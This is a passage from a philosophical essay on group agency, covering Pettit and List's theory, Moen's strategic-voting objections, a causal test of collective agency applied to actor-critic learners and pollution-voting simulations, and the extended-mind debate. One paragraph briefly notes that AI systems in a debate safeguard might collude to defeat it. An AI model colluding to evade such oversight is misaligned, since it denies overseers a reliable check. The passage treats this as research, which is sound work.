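Few groups have a spokesperson with so much power, and Pettit grants that such a group might really be one individual agent who uses other people to get what she wants. Hobbes thought that a majority of the members could play the same role, but the discursive dilemma makes that unreliable. Pettit answers that the members can construct a voice, by the straw-vote procedure or something like it, and follow that.

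Pettit then uses this idea to explain how groups make commitments. If I tell you that I intend to come to your party and then stay at home, I have two possible excuses, that I misjudged my own intentions or that I changed my mind. Pettit uses "avow" for stating an attitude in a way that gives up the first excuse, and "pledge" for giving up both. An avowal is more convincing than an ordinary report because the speaker has more to lose if she doesn't act accordingly, and a pledge is more convincing still. Commitment therefore depends on what the speaker stakes, whereas Gilbert's account of joint commitment bases it on what people owe each other.

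According to Pettit, whatever the group's voice says about the group's attitudes is automatically an avowal. The voice doesn't rely on evidence about what the group thinks, so the group can't claim afterwards that the evidence was misleading. A group can also pledge its intentions. Suppose a supplier will build a new factory only if a carmaker is certain to buy its engines. The carmaker gains by promising to buy them and by showing that it keeps its word, so it has a reason to stick to the intention even if it would otherwise reconsider. It can't pledge a belief in this way, because beliefs have to change with the evidence.

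Groups make some pledges without saying anything. If everyone expects companies to respect property and keep their promises, a company that doesn't object counts as having pledged to do so. For Hobbes, anything that can present itself to others as reliable in this way is a person. Pettit thinks group agents are persons in this functional sense, which he distinguishes from having the moral status of a person.

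Pettit's claim about avowals is too strong if members don't do what the voice directs. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very bad safety standards. Suppose the directors of a company like this announce that safety comes first, but everybody else carries on as before. The announcement alone does not seem to make safety the company's priority. Pettit could reply that a voice has authority only if the members go along with it. But directors can be sincerely mistaken about whether the members do, and then the company does have the excuse that it misjudged its own attitudes.

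### Does agency depend on aggregation?

One objection to this approach is that consistent aggregation is neither sufficient nor necessary for agency. A pollster could get a consistent set of judgments by asking three strangers about p and q and applying premise-based voting to their answers, but the strangers would not believe anything as a group, let alone act on it. As for necessity, none of List's conditions for intentional agency requires voting.

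It doesn't seem necessary either. Ants don't vote on where their colony should nest. Hobbes's merchants need only listen to their spokesperson, and a small club whose members always agree will never face the dilemma. Individual people hold inconsistent beliefs and are still agents. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, similarly argue that it isn't natural to read List and Pettit's axioms as descriptions of groups.

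List and Pettit can accept most of this. In *Collective Wisdom*, List requires a group agent to have some organisational structure for forming judgments, but this can be a voting procedure, a set of rules for deliberation, or any other mechanism that lets the group make joint declarations. The theorem then shows only that human groups can't be sure of getting rational views by copying their members' views on each question, so something else in the way they are organised has to help make their views rational.

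Occasional contradictions don't rule out agency, provided that the group can correct the ones that get in the way of action. If the worker-owners' company has decided both to buy the guard and not to spend any money on it, somebody must resolve this before ordering. Pettit complains that always following the majority makes a group insensitive to such problems and to any criticism they prompt, a complaint that doesn't apply to a group that uses the straw-vote procedure. The objection therefore shows that consistent aggregation shouldn't be part of the definition of a group agent, but not that a group could be an agent without any way of dealing with contradictions.

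### Can a group organise itself into an agent?

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds a different problem in Pettit's account. On that account, a group of people becomes an agent by coming under pressure to make its views consistent and then organising itself to do so. But it is hard to see how the group could do this without already being an agent. This is known as the bootstrapping objection.

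Townsend imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace either *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men* one evening. Two want it to replace one of the programmes, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. This might be a problem for the station, but not for the viewers, who simply disagree with one another. Three judges seem to be in the same position as the viewers. Their majority votes look irrational only if we assume that the court is already a single entity whose views ought to fit together.

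Townsend sets out an answer from Pettit's account. Unlike the viewers, the judges have a common purpose. Pettit treats this as a shared intention, which consists only of individuals' attitudes and so doesn't presuppose a group agent. It gives each judge a reason to prevent contradictions, since the court can't do its job if its findings conflict. The viewers would have such a reason too if they bought the station together. Townsend allows that this may explain the pressure to become consistent, but he denies that Pettit can explain the response to it. Adopting a procedure seems to be something the group itself does.

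Joint action seems to solve this problem as well. The strangers on the beach formed a chain without being a group agent, and three founders can likewise agree on how their new company will make decisions. Once they have any procedure, they can use it to adopt a better one. Other groups don't have to organise themselves. A court set up by a legislature, for example, has rules before its first judge arrives.

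The last step of the straw-vote procedure is harder to explain this way. The members have to decide which vote to reject when the group has no consistent view to guide them. They can do this by joint action too, but then the group needs joint action throughout its life, not only at its founding.

Townsend tentatively concludes that whether a group is a person depends partly on whether other people recognise it as one. This is plausible for pledges, because a company gains nothing by making a pledge if nobody will rely on it. It is less plausible for agency in general, because a secret society can have rules, form views and act on them for years without outsiders knowing it exists.

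## Does treating a group as an agent explain anything more?

A group can't do anything unless its members do something. If we knew what each member believed, wanted and did, we might have nothing left to explain, and calling the group an agent would be just a convenient way of talking. But realists about group agency think we can't explain what some groups do unless we treat the groups themselves as agents.

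### Why realists think we need group agents

List defends realism with an argument that has two premises:

1. We can't make sense of what certain organised groups do without attributing intentional agency to them.
2. If we can't explain an entity's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.

Together, these premises support List's provisional conclusion that such groups really are agents.

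List supports the claim about groups with examples from the social sciences. An economist who treats an airline as pursuing profit can predict that it will drop a route when fares no longer cover the cost of flying it, without knowing who sits on the board. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does. Models of the Cold War also treated each superpower as a single player. Disagreement inside a state doesn't count against this approach, as long as we still need to treat the state as an agent to explain what it does overall. For example, a cabinet may be divided over an arms treaty, but the other government still has to respond to the policy that results.

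The argument doesn't imply that every crowd is an agent. We gain nothing by attributing beliefs to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street as a group. List also leaves out workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something for everyone, because the agents in these cases are still the individuals.

The second premise comes from the naturalistic ontological attitude, the view that we should find out what exists in a domain by looking at what our best scientific theories of it can't do without. This is plausible, but it makes the case for group agents only as strong as the theories that use them, and not all social scientists use such theories. Some economists explain what a firm does by the conflicting interests of its owners, managers and workers. Competition might also make firms look like profit-maximisers, since firms that keep losing money go out of business, whatever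 anyone in them was aiming at. In *Collective agency and positive political theory* (2024), the political theorist Lars Moen describes a similar division in the study of politics. Positive political theorists, who analyse legislatures and parties in terms of individuals, typically conclude from aggregation problems that groups aren't rational decision-makers, and so aren't agents. List and Pettit conclude from the same problems that we need group agents to explain what groups do.

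Deborah Tollefsen argues for group agency on the grounds that we already explain what groups do by their beliefs and desires, and these explanations often work. For example, we explain why a bank closed a branch by saying what the bank believed and wanted. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* (2019) quotes her as saying that those who appeal only to individuals' mental states miss "real patterns of social behavior". Her argument needs this claim because success alone would be weak evidence. Astronomers once predicted the movements of the planets fairly well with a theory that put the earth at the centre. Tollefsen also accepts that if our best efforts to make sense of something fail, we have no reason to think that it is an intentional agent, so her opponents can look for groups where those efforts fail.

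### Could group agents be useful fictions?

People who reject realism can still talk about what companies want, as long as they treat such talk as a fiction. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit distinguishes three views of this kind. Group agents are expressive fictions if attributing agency to a group is only a metaphor, like calling the sea angry. They are pragmatic fictions if the agency really belongs to one or more individuals, as when people say that the palace ordered something that the king ordered. They are theoretical fictions if we don't need them in our theory of the social world. Pettit rejects all three views and defends a strong form of realism.

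The worker-owned company that gives up a pay rise, although all three of its members oppose doing so, is a difficult case for two of these views. Saying that the company decided to give up the rise isn't a metaphor for what the members want, and no single member made that decision. But the case doesn't show that group agents are more than theoretical fictions, because we can explain the decision by how the members voted on the premises and which rule they used. In *Groups as Fictional Agents* (2025), Moen allows that group agency can be a useful fiction but holds that the real agents are individuals.

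### Members who vote strategically

Moen accepts the realists' test that a group is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to explain and predict what it does. He argues that groups often fail this test because their members are also agents who adjust their votes to what they expect from one another.

The three judges in the contract case show how this works. Judge A accepts only that there was a contract, C accepts only that there was a breach, and B accepts both, so the defendant is liable if they vote honestly on the premises. But suppose that A cares more about the verdict than about the findings behind it. She can get the verdict she wants by voting against the contract:

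| | Contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no (but she believes yes) | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Court | no | yes | no |

C could achieve the same by denying the breach. If both of them lie, the court finds neither a contract nor a breach, although two of the three judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach. The verdict is the same as if they had voted directly on liability, so premise-based voting has made no difference to it. This weakens Pettit's reason for saying that a group has a mind of its own. To predict the court's findings, we need to know what the judges believe, how much they care about the verdict, and what each expects the others to do.

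In Moen's own example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose policies to reduce emissions, and they vote against the claim about warming so that the party can consistently reject these policies. The party then denies something that all its members believe and that the evidence clearly supports. Moen argues that we expect an agent's beliefs to fit the evidence it has, and that we have to look at the party's members to understand why its beliefs don't. The example is less convincing than the judges' case because the same two members also deny that the party should support such policies if emissions cause warming. The party therefore wouldn't have to support them even if everyone voted honestly. Moen answers that the lie still protects the two members in case other members lie or change their minds.

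List and Pettit recognise the problem of strategic voting, and describe a group whose members all believe a claim but vote against it, because each expects the others to do so and slightly prefers to conform. They propose organising the group so that members do best by voting honestly. For example, if the judges cared about getting the findings right, premise-based voting would give them no reason to lie. If members care about the wrong things, the group might change this by encouraging them to approve of one another's honesty. List and Pettit admit that it is hard to see how to bring this about. Moen concludes that they have described how groups could be agents under ideal conditions rather than how real groups behave.

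A better reply for realists is that members' lies needn't matter. Once the party has denied that emissions cause warming, we can predict that it will oppose targets for reducing them and attack rivals who propose such targets. The denial then functions as one of the party's beliefs, however it came about. Individual people form convenient beliefs too. Moen imagines Linda, who rejects the evidence about warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does now. He points out that Linda has no smaller agents inside her who misreport their views. That is probably true, but it concerns how her false belief arises, and the test Moen accepts is about predicting behaviour. His objection would be stronger if the party didn't act on its official view. If it denied that the climate was changing but quietly moved its headquarters away from the coast, its members' real beliefs would predict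 its behaviour better.

Another of Moen's cases seems to favour the realists. Suppose that a company lets its engineers decide whether a dam is unsafe, and its lawyers decide whether it would owe the villagers compensation if the dam were unsafe. The engineers all think that the dam is unsafe but that the company would owe nothing. The lawyers all think that the company would owe compensation for an unsafe dam, but that this one is safe. The company accepts each department's answer to its own question and concludes that it owes compensation, which nobody in either department believes. If we know that the company accepts both premises, we can predict that it will set money aside, although Moen says that such a result may look unpredictable to someone who treats the group as an agent. If we instead asked the staff whether the company owed anything, we would predict that it won't set money aside.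 An individualist who knows which department decides what can also make the right prediction, so we don't strictly need to treat the company as an agent here.

Moen doesn't claim that treating a group as an agent never works, and he doesn't reject Frank Jackson and Pettit's view that explanations at different levels can complement each other. So we could try to measure how well such explanations work for a particular group.

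### A causal test for group agents

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose counting a group as an agent if a model with one rational decision-maker correctly predicts what happens when we intervene on a more detailed model of the group. They are motivated partly by the worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of them has.

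The detailed model is a causal game. Its variables are the players' decisions, chance events and the outcomes that matter to the players, and arrows show which variables affect which. Each variable is attached to another that represents the rule governing it. For a decision, this rule is the player's strategy. We can therefore ask how a strategy would change if other parts of the game worked differently.

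An agent in this framework is a decision-maker whose strategy responds rationally to a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use a standard of rationality called best response. Whatever the other rules in the game are (call them c), the agent's strategy s must give at least as much expected utility as any alternative strategy s′:

E[U | s, c] ≥ E[U | s′, c]

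A game is in a Nash equilibrium when no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

To compare the detailed model with a simpler one, we need the idea of causal abstraction. Suppose that a detailed model describes every driver in a town, and a simple one relates the average fuel tax to the total distance driven. We can tax individual drivers in the detailed model and add up how far they drive, or we can work out the average tax and put it into the simple model. If the two totals agree for every tax we might impose, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. In general, this requires one translation for outcomes (τ) and one for interventions (ω), such that for every intervention y that we can translate:

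P(τ(V) after y, in the detailed model) = P(V* after ω(y), in the simple model)

Here V and V* are the variables in the two models. The equation must also hold when nobody intervenes. On this approach, a group is a collective agent if we can find an abstraction in which one rational decision-maker replaces several.

### Different aims, one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to actor-critic, a common design for learning programs. The actor selects an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's utility rises as its prediction gets closer to the actual reward. Neither has the actual reward as its goal, but the program as a whole seems to pursue it.

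Suppose a robot can turn left or right. It enters a good room with probability 0.6 if it turns right and 0.3 if it turns left, and otherwise enters a bad room. It gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the good room and 0.2 in the bad one. The critic's best prediction for turning right is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and for turning left it is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so the actor selects right. If we intervene and swap the chances of a reward in the two rooms, the predictions become 0.48 for right and 0.69 for left, so the actor selects left. A single agent that maximised the actual reward would make the same choice each time. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all such probabilities, so the single-agent model is an abstraction of the two-agent model.

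Treating the actor and critic as one agent solves a puzzle. A standard method for finding an agent's incentives, designed for diagrams with one agent, suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence which room the robot ends up in. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who had devised a causal test for single agents, had already suggested modelling the pair as one agent, but Jørgensen and colleagues show why this is legitimate. However, the simple model leaves out the critic, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if we interfered with the critic. If an engineer made the critic always predict a large reward for turning left, the actor would select left even if this led to no reward. Whether the pair counts as one agent therefore depends on which interventions we consider.

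Two agents can also have the same aim without forming one agent. Suppose that two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent in control of both choices would choose 1 twice. But if both players are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. The game therefore allows two outcomes and the single-agent model allows only one, so the model isn't an abstraction of the game. If each player instead assumes that the other will adapt, both choose 1 and they count as one agent.

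### Five countries and a thousand voters

Jørgensen and colleagues also ran a simulation to find out how far different voting rules make a country behave like one agent. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. Each citizen's utility had the form

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is her own country's pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Roughly, a measures what she gains from her country's pollution, b how quickly this gain tails off, and d how much the total harms her. The interventions lowered a by different amounts for different citizens, as taxes or advocacy might.

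In the simple model, each country is a single agent whose utility has the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. If a country takes the others' pollution as given, it does best where A − 2Bq − 2DQ = 0, which gives

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

So only the ratios A/B and D/B matter. Jørgensen and colleagues estimated D/B from how a country reacted when they changed preferences only in the other countries. For the random dictator voting rule, they instead used the average of the citizens' own ratios. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to predict changes in A/B from changes in citizens' preferences, and tested it on 500 more.

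They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions, and the country chooses the level of pollution that maximises the sum of the reported utilities. Citizens also make or receive payments, which are set so that nobody gains by lying. Under median voting, each citizen votes for a level of pollution and the country adopts the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, the utility function of one randomly chosen citizen determines the country's choice.

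The results show the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline is the error we get by predicting that the interventions have no effect.

| Voting rule | Error of the single-agent model | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The good result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves was to be expected. The sum of utility functions of the form above has the same form, so each country is exactly the kind of agent that the simple model describes. The result for median voting is more informative because the model was not guaranteed to fit.

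The random dictator does worse than the baseline because the same intervention can lead to very different levels of pollution, depending on which citizen becomes dictator. If the same citizen ruled every time, the model would fit her country perfectly, since her utility has the right form. But on Moen's account of realism, a group ruled by a dictator isn't an agent in its own right, because all its attitudes are the dictator's. So the test can show that a country behaves like one agent without showing whether that agent is the country or someone in it.

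Jørgensen and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say that they preferred simplicity to realism. They assumed the form of the countries' utility and that the interventions change only A/B. The baseline predicts that an intervention has no effect, so any model that captures some of the effect will do better. To find out whether agency explains anything more, we would need to compare the single-agent model with one that predicts pollution just as directly but doesn't mention goals.

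The simulation doesn't answer Moen either. The neural network needs data on how much each of the 1,000 citizens' preferences has changed, so the prediction still relies on facts about individuals. The simple model does save us from working out how all the citizens would respond to one another. Moreover, neither of the rules that did well gives voters a reason to lie. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, the payments remove that reason, and under median voting, someone who wants less pollution than the middle vote can't lower the result by asking for even less. A harder test would use voters like judge A, who can get the verdict she wants by misreporting what she believes.

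### When a group can't be an agent

Anything can pass as an agent if we may choose any utility function we like. If we assume that a stone is indifferent between all outcomes, whatever it does is a best response. Treating it as an agent then leads to no false predictions, but only because it leads to no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also changes its strategy in at least some circumstances. This excludes the stone, but something that changed its behaviour haphazardly would still pass if we assumed that it was indifferent between all outcomes.

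Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in a simple model if three conditions hold:

1. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one, and every intervention in the simple model corresponds to at least one in the detailed model.
2. The simple model keeps all the information about whatever the group's decision directly responds to.
3. Each member follows a fixed strategy, whatever changes elsewhere.

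If every room in an office building has a thermostat with a fixed setting, and an electrician rewires the heaters so that they blow cold air, the thermostats will still switch them on whenever it gets cold. No thermostat changes its strategy, so the building as a whole doesn't either. The proof generalises this. Every change to the group's surroundings in the simple model corresponds to a change in the detailed model, and the members' strategies are the same after any two such changes. Since the simple model loses no information about what the members respond to, the group must also respond to the same conditions in the same way after both changes.

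The condition about information is necessary because a simple model can make a fixed strategy look flexible. Suppose we record only the average temperature in the building. At the same average, the thermostats may switch on more heaters when some rooms are very cold and others are hot than when all rooms are similar. If a new tower next door shades half the building, the building may then seem to have changed its strategy, although every thermostat works as before.

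Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help to check AI debates, a safeguard in which two systems argue against each other. The systems might defeat the safeguard's purpose by colluding. But the proposition wouldn't apply while developers were training the systems against each other, because each system's strategy would then depend on the other's.

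## Can tools and surroundings belong to an agent, or act themselves?

A company's members are agents in their own right, but its ledgers, computers and buildings are not. These things still affect what the company does, just as a diary or a phone affects what its owner does. Some philosophers think such things can be parts of an agent. Others make the stronger claim that things and places themselves act. These claims need separate arguments, because something can be part of an agent without being an agent itself, like a person's hand.

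### Thinking with a button

In the video game Tetris, the player tries to fit falling shapes together into complete rows. To see whether a shape will fit, she can imagine it turned or press a button that turns it on the screen. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) also imagine a future player whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the computer does. We would presumably count the implant's work as part of her thinking. The computer performs the same operation, and we can't dismiss it just because it is outside her head, since whether that matters is the question.

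Clark and Chalmers conclude that part of the world is part of a cognitive process when it works in a way we would readily call cognitive if it went on in someone's head. Clark later named this the parity principle. It supports the extended mind, the thesis that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind.

The example comes from Kirsh and Maglio (1994), *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, who recorded real players' every keystroke and found that they turned shapes more often than they needed to. A shape with four orientations should need 1.5 turns on average, but players made more. When a shape had only partly appeared, they were more likely to turn it if neither the visible part nor its column showed which shape it was. Turning it revealed the whole shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Kirsh and Maglio call such actions epistemic because their main purpose is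 to make thinking easier, whereas pragmatic actions bring the player physically closer to her goal.

Turning a shape by 90 degrees with the button can take as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that turning it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, based on a pilot study in which three players judged whether two shapes were the same or mirror images. But the estimate seems to cover the whole judgement, including looking at the shapes and pressing a key. On their graph, the average times lie between 600 and 1,300 milliseconds and rise roughly in a straight line from pairs that needed no turning to pairs half a turn apart. A quarter-turn therefore seems to have added at most about 350 milliseconds, which is hardly more than the button takes. The button may still save effort, since the player doesn't have to hold an imagined shape in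 memory.

Kirsh and Maglio also came to believe that players do more of this as they improve. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, tested that claim on 173 games by 59 players, whose best qualifying scores ranged from 867 to 236,305. They counted moves such as pushing a shape to the wall and back, or turning it through more orientations than it has. Such moves were rare among the best players on all five measures, although on the most lenient measures they became more common with skill before declining. In some of these moves, players may simply have changed their minds. This version of the game showed each shape whole from the start, so players had no reason to turn it early to find out what it was.

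The parity principle requires only that some button presses serve the same function as mental rotation, so it doesn't depend on experts using the button more. The findings do suggest that players use the button when it is easier than imagining the rotation and stop when it isn't. People who think that tools merely help us think would also expect this.

### Otto's notebook

A button that works only in one game is a poor candidate for a part of someone's mind, so Clark and Chalmers turn to a case about lasting beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in it and walks there.

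Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because information counts as a belief if it plays the right role in guiding what a person does. If Otto had a twin who was identical from the skin inwards but had written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, the twin would walk to 51st Street. On their view, the twin would have a different belief from Otto, although nothing in his head was different.

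Not everything that we write down becomes a belief. Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts on matters that the notebook covers without consulting it.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth feature, that the information was consciously accepted in the past, since people may acquire beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Either choice causes trouble. If past acceptance is necessary, an entry in Otto's notebook becomes a belief partly because of something that happened in his head, which makes the head look special after all. If it isn't, and Otto carries a telephone directory that he uses constantly and trusts completely, he seems to have beliefs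 about thousands of phone numbers he has never read.

Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, uses only the first three conditions. He says they exclude a book in his home library, and mobile access to Google, because people don't automatically trust what they find there. But some people now accept whatever their phone shows them, so by these conditions, whether a phone is part of someone's mind depends on her habits.

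The most common objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street after he looks it up. Clark replies that we could also describe Inga as believing that the address is in her memory and then finding it there. We don't, because she uses her memory without having beliefs about it, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it the same way.

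Other differences between them are also smaller than they look. Somebody could steal Otto's notebook, but too much drink could disrupt Inga's memory. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep, and she still has her beliefs then. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a more serious difference, that other people can tamper with a notebook. He argues that because what we perceive may be deceptive, we have learnt to check it in ways that we don't check our memories. Clark accepts the danger but doubts that we check everything we perceive. Otto trusts his notebook automatically, though perhaps he should check it.

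### Connected to a mind or part of it?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the whole approach rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The mistake is to infer that something is part of a mind because it is connected to one. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* begins with a riddle. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Their point is that one thing can affect another constantly and reliably without being part of it. Nerves make muscles contract, for example, but they aren't parts of the muscles. Aizawa (2010), in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, recalls another of their examples, in which the heart pumps blood through the kidneys but the filtering takes place only in the kidneys.

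This would refute someone who argued that Otto's notebook is part of his mind just because he uses it a lot, but Clark's argument depends on what Otto uses it for. Clark also denies that the notebook is a cognitive system by itself, any more than a single neuron is, so he needn't say that the pencil thinks. He has complained that calling a part of a thinker "cognitive" is almost unintelligible. Aizawa replies by asking whether it is really unintelligible to call the left half of the brain cognitive. It isn't, but half a brain can do much that a neuron can't, so the example doesn't show that every part of a mind has to be cognitive by itself.

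Adams and Aizawa propose, more convincingly, that a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't derive from anything else. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, whereas the meaning of his brain states doesn't depend on any agreement. Clark imagines Martians who store images of printed words in their brains and read them later. He says we would surely count these images as part of their memory, although the words have only conventional meanings.

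Adams and Aizawa say that a cognitive process must involve some non-derived content, but they leave open how much. Clark thinks this concession ends the dispute, since Otto's brain is active whenever he looks something up. Adams and Aizawa reply that the condition still excludes processes with no such content, such as the rotation of a shape on the Tetris screen. Whether the condition is met therefore depends on how much we include in the process. Otto's whole search for the address meets it, but the closed notebook doesn't.

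Their other requirement is that cognition involve the right kind of causal process. People remember the first and last items in a list better than those in the middle, but notebooks show no such effect. Clark replies that what matters is how stored information guides reasoning and action. Suppose Otto sees a car accident. If he relies on his brain, an experimenter may later give him a false memory of the car's colour. The same trick would not alter an entry in his notebook, but either record would guide his answers in the same way.

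Whether Otto remembers with his notebook therefore depends on whether we define memory by its role or by its mechanism. List's functional definition of belief allows a committee's beliefs to be in its minutes, so anyone who accepts it has little reason to deny that Otto's beliefs can be in his notebook.

### Using a tool without containing it

Even if a notebook could be part of a mind, we might not need to say that it is. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, distinguishes extended cognition from embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on the surroundings but goes on inside the organism. For example, a man who wants to speak to his friend, the only other person in a room, doesn't need a detailed mental picture of everything there, because he can look for whatever is moving. The room makes his task easier without being part of his thinking.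 Wheeler illustrates the same distinction with a jigsaw. If cognition is extended, the pieces that someone moves around while solving the puzzle are part of her thinking in the same sense as her neurons are, whereas if it is embedded, they only help her think.

Rupert warns that something isn't necessarily part of our thinking just because we can't understand our thinking without it. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939, we need to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Rupert also discusses Daniel Dennett's example of old people who manage well at home, where familiar objects in familiar places remind them what to do next, but not in an institution. Dennett says that moving them out of their homes separates them from large parts of their minds. Rupert thinks it makes good sense to call the objects reminders without also claiming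 that they are parts of the mind.

Rupert argues that if the two views explain the evidence equally well, we should prefer the embedded one because it departs less from what we already believed. Clark and Chalmers think their own view is simpler, since mentioning the notebook every time we explain what Otto does would add a pointless step. But both sides predict the same behaviour, because Otto will find the museum with his notebook and get lost without it whether the notebook is part of his mind or an aid to it.

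We also cannot settle the matter just by asking what role the notebook plays, because we apparently need to know where the mind ends before we can describe that role. If Otto's mind ends at his skin, reading the notebook is perception, but if his mind includes the notebook, reading it passes information from one part of his mind to another, as Clark and Chalmers point out. Keith Butler tries to locate the boundary by finding where final control over action lies, which he thinks is always in the brain. But Clark observes that if only the frontal lobes had final control, this test would exclude the rest of the brain too.

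Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against Adams and Aizawa's objections. Other philosophers have looked to the study of mechanisms for a test of what counts as a part. Carl Craver proposes, roughly, that something is a component of a mechanism if changing it changes what the whole mechanism does, and changing what the whole does changes it. Otto's notebook seems to pass. If we alter the entry, he goes to the wrong street, and if we get him to look for the address, the pages turn. But his reading lamp seems to pass too, since he can't find the address when the lamp is broken, and looking for the address leads him to switch it on. Smart (2022), in *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, identifies five problems for accounts of this kind.

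### The notebook is not an agent

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto is "best regarded as an extended system" made up of an organism and external resources, it doesn't follow that the notebook is an agent. It does nothing to keep itself distinct from its surroundings, it never starts an exchange with Otto, and a wrong address in it is a failure only by Otto's standards. Otto and his notebook together have a much better claim to be an agent, because Otto carries the notebook, writes in it and corrects it when he finds a mistake.

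Being an agent doesn't prevent something from being part of another agent's mind. Clark and Chalmers mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names, and his wife Nell, who had an excellent memory for them and recognised people for him. They allow that one partner's memory could in principle hold the other's beliefs. Nell was an agent even if her memory held some of her husband's beliefs.

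The same distinction applies to companies. If staff rely on a customer database as Otto relies on his notebook, the database may hold some of the company's beliefs without having any aims of its own. Whether a tool belongs to an agent still matters in practice. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Altering Otto's notebook, for example, would be much more like tampering with his memory than like scribbling in a library book.

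### A speed bump, a potter's wheel and a scanner

In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), the French sociologist Bruno Latour makes the much stronger claim that anything that changes a state of affairs is an actor. His more general term is "actant", which he took from the study of stories, where a hero, a storm or a magic ring can move the plot forward.

One of Latour's examples, in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), is a speed bump on a university campus. Drivers might obey a road sign out of concern for the students' safety, but they slow down for the bump to protect their cars' suspension, whether or not they care about the students. Latour says the engineers have delegated a police officer's work to concrete, and notes that people call these bumps "sleeping policemen".

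The speed bump makes a difference, but it fails the minimal conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency. It has a physical edge but does nothing to maintain it. It also isn't the source of its exchanges with cars, because the drivers do the moving, and the council changed the conditions of driving when it built the bump. A bump that used a sensor to rise only in front of speeding cars would come closer, since it would change those conditions itself. But if it rose in front of an ambulance by mistake, it would fail by the council's standard, not its own. Latour doesn't claim that the bump meets such conditions. He replaces them with the test of whether something makes a difference, which the stone and the thermostat can also pass. "Actant" is a useful word for whatever affects the outcome, but calling something an actant doesn't show that it is an agent in the minimal sense.

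The archaeologist Lambros Malafouris gives material things a larger role. In *At the Potter's Wheel* (2008), he describes how a potter's fingers adjust to the wetness of the clay and the speed of the wheel faster than she could work out what to do. He uses Searle's distinction between an intention formed in advance and an intention in the action itself. The potter may decide beforehand to make a bowl, but she doesn't decide on each small movement. Malafouris concludes that agency arises in the activity, and that we can't divide it between the potter and the wheel.

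A heavy wheel keeps spinning between kicks, but supplying energy doesn't make it the source of the action, just as the wind isn't the agent when a bird glides. The potter decides when to speed the wheel up and when to stop it. If the bowl collapses, it fails by her standard or her customer's, since the wheel has no point of view. Malafouris can reply that he meant the potter, wheel and clay acting together, not the wheel alone, so he changes the condition about individuality. This larger system has a goal and can fail at it. But it exists only while the potter is working, and she puts it together and takes it apart.

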